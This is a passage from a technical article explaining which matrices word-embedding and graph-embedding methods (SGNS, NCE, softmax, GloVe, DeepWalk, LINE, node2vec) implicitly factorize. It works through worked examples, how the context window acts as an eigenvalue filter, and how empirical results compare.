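The first term increases with x and the second decreases. The derivative with respect to x is

#(w, c) σ(−x) − [k #(w) #(c) / N] σ(x)

At the maximum the derivative is zero. Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = e^x, this gives

e^x = #(w, c) N / (k #(w) #(c))

and taking logarithms gives

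x = PMI(w, c) − log k

So the best dot product is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the pair occurs in the text to how often it is drawn as a negative sample. For cold and cool in the four-word corpus, this is 1.10, their PMI, when k = 1, and −0.51 when k = 5.

The word2vec software instead draws context words in proportion to their counts raised to the power 3/4, as Levy and Goldberg mention in a footnote. It therefore picks common words a little less often than it would using the raw counts. The same calculation now adds ¼ log p(c), plus a constant, to every entry in c's column. This raises the entries for common context words relative to those for rare ones, and the matrix is no longer symmetric.

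### What other losses give

Noise-contrastive estimation (NCE) also trains a network to tell real words from random ones. Unlike negative sampling, the version of NCE in *Learning word embeddings efficiently with noise-contrastive estimation* (Mnih and Kavukcuoglu) subtracts log(k q(w)) from the score before applying σ, where q(w) is the probability of drawing w at random. This correction cancels the effect of the random draws, so the best score is log P(w | c), the log probability of the word given its context. Levy and Goldberg give the NCE target as log P(w | c) − log k, which differs only by a constant. *Notes on Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling* (Dyer, 2014) points out that NCE and negative sampling coincide only if the random draws are uniform and k equals the size of the vocabulary. Otherwise, negative sampling doesn't recover the probabilities of a language model.

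Most language models use the softmax function instead. It exponentiates the scores of all the words in the vocabulary and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities. Adding the same number to every score for a context leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it cancels in the division. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) proved that a table of scores reproduces the true probabilities if and only if the entry for each word w and context c is log P(w | c) plus a constant that depends only on c. In a language model, a context is the whole preceding text, so the table has a row for each text rather than for each word.

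GloVe skips prediction altogether. Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014), in *GloVe*, fit the logarithms of the counts directly by weighted least squares:

(dot product) + b_w + b_c ≈ log #(w, c)

The method learns a bias b_w for each word and a bias b_c for each context. Qi, Bagheri and colleagues (2024), in *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings*, cite earlier findings that the learned biases closely track log #(w) and log #(c). If they matched exactly, the dot product would be PMI − log N. But the loss doesn't force them to match, so it doesn't determine the split between biases and dot products.

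An invented table of 100 pairs shows how the targets differ. None of its counts is zero.

| | cold | hot | the | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | 7 | 1 | 12 | 20 |
| hot | 1 | 7 | 12 | 20 |
| the | 12 | 12 | 36 | 60 |

The word "the" occurs with every word exactly as often as chance predicts. The only association is between "cold" and "hot", which occur together less often than chance predicts.

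| Loss | Target | cold–cold | cold–hot | cold–the | the–cold | the–the | Strongest mode other than cold against hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGNS, k = 1 | PMI | 0.56 | −1.39 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| SGNS, k = 15 | PMI − log 15 | −2.15 | −4.09 | −2.71 | −2.71 | −2.71 | 8.69 |
| GloVe, biases included | log count | 1.95 | 0 | 2.48 | 2.48 | 3.58 | 6.37 |
| NCE or softmax | log probability of the column word given the row word | −1.05 | −3.00 | −0.51 | −1.61 | −0.51 | 4.72 |

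(The last column gives singular values, since the fourth matrix is not symmetric.)

All four matrices have a mode (1, −1, 0) that contrasts cold with hot, with strength log 7, or 1.95. It is the strongest mode for SGNS with k = 1, but in the other three matrices, a mode that gives all three words the same sign is stronger. If all errors counted equally, a one-dimensional embedding would separate cold from hot under SGNS with k = 1 but not under the other losses.

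Every target here is the log count plus a number for the row and a number for the column. These added numbers cancel in the comparison between "cold" and "hot", and subtracting the row and column means makes all four matrices identical. But a network with few dimensions approximates the matrix before this subtraction, so the row and column numbers can take up the strongest modes. In GloVe, the biases can absorb these numbers instead.

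Softmax does not determine even the order of the modes, because any constant can be added to each row. Subtracting each row's mean from the last matrix reduces its leading mode from 4.72 to 1.96, almost equal to the mode that contrasts cold with hot.

All four losses share the logarithm, which has its own effect on the modes. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) studies an artificial corpus in which each word is a combination of yes-or-no attributes, and each attribute contributes a separate factor to the probability that two words occur together. Taking logs turns the product into a sum, so in the simplest case the PMI matrix has one meaningful mode per attribute, whereas the matrix of raw probabilities also has modes for combinations of attributes. Embeddings from the log matrix solved analogies better than those from the raw matrix, and their accuracy levelled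 off at high dimension.

### Enough dimensions for every entry

The SGNS derivation assumes that training can adjust each dot product without changing the others, which requires long vectors. *InfiniteWalk* (2020) states the condition as a dimension at least as large as the vocabulary, though it notes that later work relaxed the assumptions. Levy and Goldberg's experiments used a vocabulary of 189,533 words and at most 1,000 dimensions.

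The shortfall may matter less than it seems from those numbers. According to *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (2015), vectors of about 300 dimensions already approximate the PMI matrix closely. Levy and Goldberg's result doesn't explain why, because it doesn't address the rank of the matrix.

Yang and colleagues proved that a language model must get the probabilities wrong for at least one context if its dimension is more than one below the rank of the log-probability matrix. They suspected that this rank is very high for natural language, possibly as high as the vocabulary size of around 100,000, while the models of the time had a few hundred dimensions. This is compatible with the finding about PMI, because a table with a row for every preceding text can hold far more detail than a table of word pairs.

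*Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) compares word2vec vectors trained on text8, a small Wikipedia corpus, with the vectors that the PMI matrix implies, given the trained context vectors. For the 10,000 most common words, the correlation between a word's two vectors was mostly between 0.5 and 0.8, so PMI accounts for a good part of the embeddings but not all. Some of the gap comes from word2vec's training tricks, and some may come from replacing the infinite entries of the PMI matrix with 0 for the comparison.

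### Pairs that never occur

If #(w, c) = 0, the first term of the SGNS formula vanishes. The second term increases as x falls, so it has no maximum at a finite x. The target entry is therefore minus infinity, and training keeps lowering the dot product in smaller and smaller steps.

Most cells in a co-occurrence matrix are empty. In the four-word corpus, 10 of the 16 are, and Pennington and colleagues report 75–95% for real corpora. Dey, Singer and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings as Statistical Estimators*, distinguish two cases. Some pairs may be impossible in the language, so no amount of text would fill the cell. Others are just rare, and a larger corpus would include them. The true PMI of a rare pair is finite, and the estimate is infinite only because the corpus happens not to contain the pair.

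GloVe avoids taking the log of zero by giving unseen pairs zero weight, which leaves their dot products unconstrained. Computing eigenvectors, however, requires a value in every cell. Positive PMI and smoothing (adding a small count to every pair) both supply one. Levy and Goldberg also proposed shifted positive PMI, max(PMI − log k, 0), to mirror the SGNS target. In *Why So Down?*, Salle and Villavicencio (2019) instead clipped PMI at −2, which keeps most of the negative values they observed.

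These fixes lead to different predictions for the four-word corpus. The last column gives cool's distance from the centre divided by cold's distance, in the mode that slopes from cold to hot.

| Fix | cold–cool | cool–warm | Unseen pairs | Cool's distance ÷ cold's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive PMI | 1.10 | 0.41 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Shifted positive PMI, k = 2 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| PMI clipped at −2 | 1.10 | 0.41 | −2 | 0.68 |
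| Add 1 to every count | 0.38 | 0.20 | −0.49 to −0.13 | 0.62 |

Shifted positive PMI removes the most structure. With k = 2 it removes the link between cool and warm, splitting the chain into two unconnected pairs. With k = 3 every entry is 0. The exact SGNS target preserves the differences between entries because it only subtracts log k from each one.

Smoothing the counts gives a spacing of 0.62, the same as the adjacency matrix, regardless of the amount added. Every pair in this corpus occurs either once or never, so the log of the smoothed count takes only two values, and the row and column terms of PMI cancel in this mode. Smoothed PMI and zero-filled PMI therefore give different geometries, although both are called PMI.

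Performance on language tasks doesn't settle which fix to prefer. Salle and Villavicencio trained embeddings on 3.8 billion words of Wikipedia, using a method that explicitly fits a chosen matrix. Positive PMI and PMI clipped at −2 both solved 80.3% of semantic analogies, such as those about capital cities. Clipping at −2 did somewhat better on grammatical analogies, solving 65.1% against 62.2%. Smoothing did consistently worse than clipping. Embeddings that used only the negative values were almost useless for semantic tasks but nearly as good as the rest at identifying parts of speech. The negative entries therefore carry information, mostly about grammar, that positive PMI discards.

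### The limit of long softmax training

A theorist can fill the empty cells by hand, but in a network, training determines their values. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (Zhao, Behnia and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this process under softmax. A word that never follows a context should have probability zero, which no finite score can give it. The scores therefore grow without limit, so they can't be found by setting the derivative to zero.

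They studied the best solutions under a penalty on the size of the vectors, and let the penalty shrink toward zero as a stand-in for ever longer training. The score matrix then splits into two parts:

scores ≈ L_in + R · L_mm

L_in stays finite and gives the words seen after a context the right relative probabilities. L_mm is a fixed matrix that depends only on which words follow which contexts, not on how often. Its multiplier R grows without limit, so R L_mm eventually dominates L_in, and L_mm sets the directions of the embeddings.

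Suppose "hot" follows one context 99% of the time and "cold" follows it 1% of the time, while the two words are equally likely after another context. The log-probability matrix has very different entries for these two contexts. But in the limit of long training, the contexts' vectors point in the same direction because the same two words follow both. The frequencies affect only L_in, which becomes small by comparison.

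L_mm takes a lot of computation, so Zhao and colleagues approximate it with a simpler table. Each entry is 1 if the pair occurs and 0 if it doesn't, minus the average over the vocabulary for that context. For the four-word corpus, the table before this subtraction is the adjacency matrix, and the subtraction doesn't change the slope from cold to hot. The approximation therefore puts cool at 0.62 of cold's distance, whereas positive PMI puts it at 0.83.

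To test the theory, they trained a four-layer transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on simplified children's stories with a vocabulary of 104 words and about 400 distinct contexts. The similarities among its embeddings resembled the predicted ones, and a 12-layer transformer trained on 100 stories matched the simpler table about as well. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, then examined the modes of this table for sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is…". The first mode separates plants from animals, and the second separates mammals from other animals. They conclude that next-word training itself leads to the seen-or-unseen table, whereas earlier researchers chose PMI by hand.

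The example with plants and animals is weak evidence for that choice, since PMI would probably separate the same groups. The theory also assumes at least as many dimensions as words and training until the loss reaches its minimum. The four-layer transformer met both conditions, with 128 dimensions for 104 words. Language models with large vocabularies usually have far fewer dimensions than words. Zhao and colleagues say that their analysis also covers SGNS, which suggests that the PMI result describes the seen pairs, but that the unseen pairs would have more influence after long training.

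### One product, two tables of vectors

Even where the PMI result holds exactly, it determines only the product WCᵀ of the word table and the context table. Multiplying the first column of W by 10 and dividing the first column of C by 10 leaves every dot product between a word and a context unchanged, and so leaves the loss unchanged. But if the months formed a circle in the first two columns of W, they now form an ellipse ten times as long as it is wide.

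More generally, for any invertible matrix R, replacing W with WR and C with C(R⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the product unchanged. If R is a rotation, all distances and angles between word vectors also stay the same. For this reason, Yin and Shen (2018), in *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding*, compare embeddings by WWᵀ, the dot products among the words. If R stretches some directions more than others, distances and angles can change. Splitting Σ evenly between the two tables gives word vectors UΣ^½, but Yin and Shen allow any exponent α from 0 to 1 and report that different values work best for different language tasks. With α = 0, all the modes that the embedding keeps are equally strong.

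Predicting the geometry therefore requires an assumption beyond the target matrix, such as a penalty on the squared size of the vectors. This penalty is lowest when W and C share each singular value equally, which is why Zhao and colleagues obtain α = ½. The SGNS loss that Levy and Goldberg analysed has no such penalty.

The derivation also doesn't cover the case where the vectors have too few dimensions to reproduce the target. Many matrices of rank d then come close to it, and which one is best depends on the entry weights. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) points out that Levy and Goldberg (2014) found the target but not the matrix-factorization loss that goes with it.

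### SGNS against singular value decomposition in 2014

Levy and Goldberg compared the vectors that SGNS learned with vectors calculated directly by applying singular value decomposition (SVD) to the shifted positive PMI matrix. They used 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, with a window of two words on each side. They then computed the SGNS loss for both sets of vectors and measured how far each loss was from the theoretical optimum.

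| Method | Dimensions | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD | 100 | 26.1% | 95.8% | 266% |
| SVD | 1,000 | 24.2% | 94.9% | 265% |
| SGNS | 100 | 31.4% | 39.3% | 7.8% |
| SGNS | 1,000 | 7.4% | 7.1% | 6.0% |

SVD was slightly closer at k = 1 with up to 500 dimensions, but SGNS was closer in every other setting, and only SGNS gained much from extra dimensions. Levy and Goldberg suspected that the many zeros in the clipped matrix were pulling the SVD solution toward an all-zero matrix.

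They also reported that the clipped matrix, before any factorization, came within 0.0001% of the optimum. That figure doesn't fit the loss as they define it. With k = 15, an entry stays positive only if the pair occurs more than 15 times as often as chance, which can be true of at most one negative sample in 15. Each of the other samples has a dot product of 0 and adds log 2 to the loss, so the clipped matrix has a loss of at least 9.7 per real pair, compared with only 3.7 for a matrix with −log 15 in every entry.

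With each method at its best setting, SVD agreed slightly better than SGNS with human ratings of word similarity, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.74 on two sets of word pairs, against 0.67 and 0.72. SGNS did much better on grammatical analogies, with 63% correct against 45% for SVD. Levy and Goldberg guessed that this was because the SGNS loss gives more weight to frequent word-context pairs, while SVD counts all errors equally.

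But their comparison changed the matrix along with the weights, since SVD factorized a clipped version of the SGNS target. Dey and colleagues later tested the effect of clipping on simulated text, generated from 500 words with a known PMI matrix in which any two words could occur together. They tried to recover the shifted matrix with 100-dimensional vectors and k = 10. SVD of the clipped matrix was far off, and its error grew as the corpus got larger. A variant of SVD that treats unseen pairs as missing values and estimates them from the rest was about as accurate as word2vec. In this artificial language, at least, clipping explains most of the difference in how accurately SVD and word2vec recover the matrix.

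## How the context window reshapes the matrix

The SGNS target depends on the text only through the pair counts, which depend on the context window. For graphs, the window's effect on the matrix has an exact formula because methods such as DeepWalk generate their "text" by a known random process.

DeepWalk starts at a node and repeatedly steps to a random neighbour of the current node. It treats the list of visited nodes as a sentence and trains a skip-gram model on many such sentences, with nodes in place of words. DeepWalk's preferred settings are 80 walks of length 40 from every node and a window of T = 10.

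### The DeepWalk matrix

For DeepWalk with negative sampling, Qiu and colleagues derived the target matrix

log [ (vol(G)/T) (P + P² + … + P^T) D⁻¹ ] − log b

As before, vol(G) is the sum of all degrees and b is the number of negative samples per real pair. The logarithm acts on each entry separately. P^r is the r-th matrix power of P, and its entry (i, j) is the probability that a walk from node i is at node j r steps later.

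The derivation has four steps:

1. In a very long walk, the share of time spent at node i settles at d_i/vol(G), where d_i is the node's degree. The probability of being at i now and at j in r steps is therefore (d_i/vol(G)) (P^r)_ij.
2. The window pairs each node with those up to T steps before and after it. On an undirected graph, a long walk has the same statistics backward as forward, so both directions give the same probabilities. Averaging over the T distances gives p(i, j).
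3. PMI divides p(i, j) by p(i) p(j), which is d_i d_j / vol(G)². This leaves vol(G)/d_j times the average of the (P^r)_ij.
4. SGNS takes the logarithm and subtracts log b.

The proof assumes that the graph is connected, undirected and not bipartite. In a bipartite graph, the nodes form two sets and every link joins one set to the other, so a walk alternates between the sets. The proof also assumes infinitely long walks. If the walks are short, their starting points can still affect the counts, even with infinitely many walks. *Convergence Guarantees for the DeepWalk Embedding on Block Models* (2024) notes that the limiting matrix takes different forms depending on whether the walk length, the number of walks or the window size goes to infinity.

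Qiu and colleagues make two more assumptions, both about the loss. They draw negative samples in proportion to degree, without the 3/4 power, and they use negative sampling, whereas the original DeepWalk used a fast variant of softmax. For ordinary softmax, Yang and Liu (2015), in *Comprehend DeepWalk as Matrix Factorization*, had already found that the target matrix is the logarithm of (P + … + P^T)/T, plus an arbitrary constant for each row. That matrix has no factor D⁻¹, so nodes of high degree have larger entries in their columns. Kojaku, Radicchi and colleagues (2023), in *Network community detection via neural embeddings*, note that DeepWalk tends to learn degree as its main dimension, which fits the softmax formula. However, they use "node2vec" for the matrix that Qiu and colleagues call DeepWalk's.

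### LINE and node2vec

With the narrowest window, T = 1, the sum contains only P, and PD⁻¹ = D⁻¹AD⁻¹. DeepWalk's target is then the LINE matrix from the first section, although LINE samples links directly instead of taking random walks.

Every unlinked pair has an entry of minus infinity in LINE's matrix. A wider window makes more of these entries finite. On a ring of eleven nodes, nine of the eleven entries in each row are minus infinity with a window of T = 1, and none are at T = 5, because a walk can then reach every node within five steps.

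The method node2vec changes the walk itself. Its next step depends on the current node and on the node before it, which makes it a second-order walk. Suppose the walk has just moved from node w to node v. The possible next nodes get these weights:

- 1/p for returning to w
- 1 for a neighbour of v that is also a neighbour of w
- 1/q for any other neighbour of v

Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives the probabilities. A small p keeps the walk near where it has been, and a small q sends it outward.

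In a graph of two triangles joined by a single link, each triangle has one bridge node of degree 3 and two outer nodes of degree 2. A walk that has just moved from an outer node to its bridge node can go back, go to the other outer node or cross to the other triangle. DeepWalk gives each option a probability of 1/3. With p = 1 and q = 1/2, node2vec crosses with probability 1/2 and takes each of the other options with probability 1/4.

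For node2vec, the target is still PMI minus log b, but the probabilities come from a table indexed by the previous node, the current node and the node r steps later. Qiu and colleagues give a formula for each entry and leave the matrix form to future research. Powers of P no longer give the r-step probabilities, so the analysis below covers node2vec only when p = q = 1, which makes its walk the same as DeepWalk's.

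### A filter on the eigenvalues

To study how the window affects the modes, Qiu and colleagues set aside the logarithm and the constant log b. That leaves the average of the powers of P, multiplied by D⁻¹. Let S again be D^(−1/2)AD^(−1/2), the normalized adjacency matrix, with eigenvectors w₁, w₂, … and eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …. Then

(1/T)(P + … + P^T) D⁻¹ = D^(−1/2) [ f(λ₁) w₁w₁ᵀ + f(λ₂) w₂w₂ᵀ + … ] D^(−1/2)

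where

f(x) = (x + x² + … + x^T) / T

Inside the square brackets, the window changes only the strengths of the modes, through the function f, which acts as a filter. An eigenvalue of 1 stays 1 for every T. At T = 10, an eigenvalue of 0.9 becomes 0.59, one of 0.5 becomes 0.10, and one of −0.9 becomes −0.03. Wide windows therefore keep the smoothest modes and suppress the others, including the jagged modes with negative eigenvalues. In Cora, a small citation network, the lowest eigenvalue of S is −0.971, and Qiu and colleagues found that a window of ten filters out all the negative eigenvalues and the small positive ones.

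A ring of eleven nodes shows the effect without interference from the degrees, since every node has the same degree and D is a multiple of the identity. (A ring of twelve is bipartite, so the proof doesn't cover it.) The modes are pairs of waves with eigenvalues cos(2πm/11), where m is the number of waves around the ring. The table omits the flat mode and gives each pair's strength before the logarithm, relative to the slowest pair.

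| Waves around the ring | Eigenvalue of S | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 3 | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| 4 | −0.65 | −0.78 | −0.15 | −0.14 | −0.09 |
| 5 | −0.96 | −1.14 | −0.03 | −0.29 | −0.04 |

At T = 1, the most jagged pair is the strongest in absolute value, so singular value decomposition puts it first. Plotting that pair would also place the nodes on a circle, but with neighbours almost opposite each other. At T = 10, the slowest pair is about six times as strong as any other, and its plot places neighbours side by side. (The jagged pair partly recovers at T = 5 because its eigenvalue is close to −1. Its powers alternate in sign and cancel best when T is even.)

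Wider windows can help on sparse graphs, where direct links carry little information about each node. *Exact Recovery of Community Structures Using DeepWalk and Node2vec* (Zhang and Tang, 2021) analyzes stochastic block models, which are random graphs with hidden groups. It proves that factorizing the matrix and clustering the result still recovers every node's group with high probability as the graph gets sparser, provided the window and the graph are large enough.

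### Why the embeddings are not the normalized Laplacian's eigenvectors

S shares its eigenvectors with the symmetric-normalized Laplacian, but two more steps separate the filtered eigenvalues from the target. The shared eigenvectors therefore don't establish that DeepWalk's embeddings are rescaled versions of those eigenvectors, although Kojaku and colleagues claim an "equivalence" between the two in their abstract.

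The first is the pair of factors D^(−1/2), which turn the eigenvectors of S into those of the transition matrix. These vectors are generally not orthogonal when degrees differ. DeepWalk's target is symmetric, so its eigenvectors are generally mixtures of these vectors. The mixture depends on the filter, so the window can change the shapes of the modes as well as their strengths.

The second is the logarithm, which acts on each entry separately and so has no simple effect on eigenvectors. Qiu and colleagues say that good tools for analyzing it are not available, so their algorithm has to compute it explicitly. For the matrix before the logarithm, they proved that the s-th largest singular value is at most the s-th largest |f(λ)| divided by the smallest degree, but this bound does not constrain the singular vectors.

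The two triangles illustrate both steps. In the mode that separates them, the two outer nodes of one triangle have the value 1 and its bridge node has the value x. The corresponding nodes of the other triangle have the values −1 and −x.

| Matrix | x at T = 3 | x at T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric-normalized Laplacian | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Transition matrix, random-walk Laplacian | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| DeepWalk matrix before the logarithm | 0.64 | 0.61 |
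| DeepWalk matrix after the logarithm | 0.50 | 0.58 |

The two Laplacians do not depend on the window size T. At T = 10, the DeepWalk matrix is closer to the random-walk Laplacian than to the symmetric-normalized one. At T = 3, the logarithm moves the bridge nodes farther toward the middle than the factors of D do.

On the ring, the logarithm leaves the eigenvectors unchanged but alters their strengths. At T = 10, the ratio of the two-wave pair's strength to the slowest pair's is 0.16 before the logarithm and −0.07 after it. The negative ratio means a network with tied weights could not learn the two-wave pair at all. If the negative entries are replaced with 0, as in positive PMI, widening the window from 1 to 10 reduces the ratio only from 0.49 to 0.44, so this clipping removes most of the filter's effect on the pair.

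Kojaku and colleagues assume a wide window, which makes PMI values close to zero, so they can approximate log(1 + ε) as ε. They describe the remaining factors of D as a linear transformation of the eigenvectors. Their main result concerns random graphs with equal communities and a high average degree. All nodes in these graphs have nearly the same degree, so the factors of D have little effect. They conclude that node2vec can detect communities in such graphs up to the theoretical limit, the level of mixing beyond which no algorithm does better than chance. Spectral embedding with the normalized Laplacian has the same limit.

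Their simulations on graphs of 100,000 nodes support this when the average degree is 50. But at an average degree of 5, node2vec found the communities much better than Laplacian eigenmaps, a standard spectral embedding. If both methods used the same eigenvectors, they should perform about equally well. Kojaku and colleagues leave the reason for node2vec's advantage to future work. The logarithm may explain it, since the linear approximation assumes PMI values near zero, but their experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

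### The limit of very wide windows

In *InfiniteWalk*, Chanpuriya and Musco let the window grow without limit. After many steps, a walk has forgotten where it began, and its probability of being at node j is d_j/vol(G) from any starting point. With b = 1, every PMI value therefore shrinks to zero, roughly in proportion to 1/T. Multiplying the target matrix M_T by T keeps the differences visible, and the limit is

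M_∞ = J + vol(G) D^(−1/2) [ (I − S)⁺ − I ] D^(−1/2)

where J is the matrix of all ones. The symbol ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, which keeps a symmetric matrix's eigenvectors, replaces each nonzero eigenvalue μ with 1/μ and leaves zero eigenvalues at zero.

The pseudoinverse comes from the filter. For an eigenvalue λ between −1 and 1, the sum λ + λ² + … + λ^T approaches λ/(1 − λ) as T grows. This limit equals 1/μ − 1, where μ = 1 − λ is the corresponding eigenvalue of the normalized Laplacian. The logarithm drops out because T log(1 + c/T) approaches c for any fixed c. The rule missing from the first section is therefore to replace μ with 1/μ − 1, which turns small Laplacian eigenvalues into large strengths. On the eleven-node ring, the pair with two waves has 0.13 times the strength of the slowest pair.

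The factors of D remain in the limit, so M_∞ also involves the combinatorial Laplacian L. Up to a constant factor, M_∞ is L⁺ minus D⁻¹, plus a matrix of rank at most three. For the two triangles, the bridge node's value x is 0.61 for M_∞ and 0.56 for L. So even an infinitely wide window doesn't exactly reproduce the eigenvectors of any of the three Laplacians.

The same formula also gives an approximation for ordinary windows:

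M_T ≈ log(J + M_∞/T)

In practice, zero or negative entries of J + M_∞/T must be replaced with a small positive number before taking the logarithm. The approximation drops a term containing λ^(T+1), so it works well when all the eigenvalues other than 1 are well below 1 in magnitude. On three real networks, the largest of these eigenvalues was between 0.50 and 0.80. After negative PMI values were clipped in both the approximate and true matrices, the error was between 0.1% and 4% of the size of the true matrix at T = 10, but over 100% at T = 1.

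T appears in this approximation only as a divisor inside the logarithm. The logarithm is almost a straight line over the relevant values when T is large, but it compresses large positive values and stretches negative ones when T is small. *InfiniteWalk* therefore interprets the window size largely as controlling the strength of the nonlinearity.

### Tests on real networks

Qiu and colleagues turned their formula into an algorithm called NetMF, which computes the matrix, replaces negative entries with 0 and factorizes the result by singular value decomposition. They compared it with LINE and DeepWalk, which learn from samples. A simple classifier predicted the labels of nodes, such as bloggers' interests, from 128-dimensional embeddings. It was trained on the labels of 10% of the nodes, or 1% for Flickr. The table gives micro-F1 scores in percent, which combine precision and recall over all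 labels.

| Network | LINE | NetMF, T = 1 | DeepWalk, T = 10 | NetMF, T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlogCatalog (friendships between bloggers) | 23.6 | 33.0 | 29.3 | 38.4 |
| Protein interactions | 10.9 | 16.0 | 12.1 | 18.2 |
| Wikipedia (word co-occurrences) | 41.8 | 49.9 | 36.1 | 46.2 |
| Flickr (user contacts) | 25.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

When the methods used the same window, NetMF did better in every comparison except the one with LINE on Flickr. On macro-F1, which weights rare and common labels equally, its lead was less consistent, as it tied with DeepWalk on Wikipedia and lost to LINE on Wikipedia and Flickr.

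These results show that the formula is useful, but suggest that DeepWalk's vectors differ noticeably from those the formula gives. NetMF at T = 10 factorizes a clipped version of DeepWalk's own target, yet it scored 4 to 10 points higher than DeepWalk. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gap to sampling, since a limited number of walks gives only rough estimates of the probabilities. But NetMF also differs from DeepWalk in clipping the matrix and weighting all errors equally, so sampling may not fully explain the gap.

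The wide window performed better on three networks, and the narrow one did better on Wikipedia. The Wikipedia network already links words that occur within two positions of each other, and its average degree is 77. Qiu and colleagues infer that short-range connections are enough to describe it.

*InfiniteWalk* repeated the test on three of the four networks. Embeddings from M_∞ alone did poorly, but applying the logarithm made them competitive with DeepWalk and only slightly worse than NetMF overall. Setting T = 10 worked better on the blog and protein networks, while T = 1 worked better on Wikipedia, the same pattern as when the window itself changes. The pattern held even though the approximation is very inaccurate at T = 1.

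Chanpuriya and Musco tested a cruder method. They computed L⁺ and replaced each entry with 1 if it reached a chosen cutoff and 0 otherwise. Factorizing the resulting binary matrix matched NetMF on the protein network and nearly matched it on BlogCatalog, but did less well on Wikipedia. They conclude that DeepWalk and similar methods improve on classical spectral embedding mainly by applying a nonlinearity to each matrix entry.

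That is good evidence that some nonlinearity matters for classification. It also means we can't tell from classification scores which matrix a network follows, because a logarithm and a simple cutoff produce different matrices but similar scores.

### Windows that favour nearby items

The formulas so far give all T distances equal weight, but the word2vec software does not. According to Goldberg and Levy (2014), in *word2vec Explained*, it draws a new window size at random from 1 to T for each word in the text. A neighbour at distance 1 always falls inside the window, while one at distance T does so only once in T draws. On average, distance r has weight 1 − (r − 1)/T. GloVe uses the weight 1/r instead. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* gives the weights for a window of four:

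| Distance | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 1 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| GloVe | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

Abu-El-Haija, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017), in *Watch Your Step*, worked out what this does to random walks. The expected counts contain a weighted sum q₁P + q₂P² + … + q_T P^T in place of the plain average, so the filter becomes

f(x) = (q₁x + q₂x² + … + q_T x^T) / (q₁ + … + q_T)

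Both schemes put more weight on short distances, which weakens the filter. On the eleven-node ring with T = 10, the relative strength of the pair with two waves is 0.16 with equal weights, 0.22 with word2vec's and 0.30 with GloVe's. Equal weights would give about the same ratio as word2vec's scheme over five or six steps, and about the same as GloVe's over three. A stated window of ten can therefore correspond to quite different matrices, depending on the weights.

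Abu-El-Haija and colleagues point out that DeepWalk and many of its successors also use a random window size, because they run on word2vec code. The closed form with equal weights therefore doesn't exactly describe the software. This mismatch may explain some of the gap between DeepWalk and NetMF.

The best weights depend on the graph. Abu-El-Haija and colleagues removed half the links from several networks, trained embeddings on the rest and scored how well the embeddings ranked the missing links above unlinked pairs, with 100 being perfect and 50 being chance. With 64-dimensional node2vec embeddings, widening the window from 2 to 5 lowered the score from 79.7 to 70.6 on a protein network but raised it from 90.6 to 91.8 on a network of physics co-authors.

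They also trained the weights q₁, q₂, … along with the embeddings. The learned weights quickly fell to zero with distance on the protein network and a Facebook network, but remained substantial at long distances on a network of votes among Wikipedia users. These patterns were consistent with the window sizes that worked best in manual tuning. The method scored 89.8 on the protein network, but it also used a different loss from node2vec, so the learned weights may not be the only reason for that score.

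The filter formula does not apply to text, because a sentence is not a random walk on the graph of adjacent words. In "cold cool warm hot", the word two positions after "cold" is always "warm", whereas a random walk on the same four-word chain would return to "cold" half the time. Text therefore needs a separate table of probabilities for each distance, and the target contains the weighted average of these tables. The tables may have different eigenvectors, so a wider window can change the shapes of the modes even before the logarithm is applied.

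Other details of the software affect the window. Goldberg and Levy explain that word2vec deletes rare words, and many occurrences of very common ones, before it forms the word-context pairs. The remaining words move closer together, so the window reaches farther in the original text than its stated size suggests. The window can also reach less far, because in practice it often stops at the end of a sentence, as *Redefining Context Windows for Word Embedding Models* (2017) notes.

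The window also changes which words are close together. Narrow windows tend to group words that can replace each other in a sentence, while wide windows tend to group words on the same topic. *Redefining Context Windows for Word Embedding Models* reports that narrow windows do better on tests of word similarity and wide ones do better on analogies. Word2vec's weights and GloVe's give different matrices, but the choice between them seems to matter less for such tests. *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* found the difference inconsequential for performance.

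## How weighting and training time select the low-rank approximation

The loss and the context window determine the target matrix, but embeddings usually have too few dimensions to reproduce it. Some entries then have to be wrong, and training trades errors in one entry against errors in another. With a squared-error loss, this trade depends on the entry weights G_ij in

Σ G_ij (M_ij − X_ij)²

where M is the target matrix and X, the table of dot products between word and context vectors, has rank at most d.

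With equal weights, the low-rank approximation keeps the d strongest modes of M, but unequal weights can change which modes it keeps. In an invented four-word vocabulary, "cold" and "hot" each have probability 0.4, and "frigid" and "torrid" each have probability 0.1. Each entry of the target matrix is the ratio of observed to chance co-occurrence, minus 1. The entry is 0.3 for cold or hot with itself and −0.3 for cold with hot. The corresponding values for frigid and torrid are 0.9 and −0.9, and every other entry is 0.

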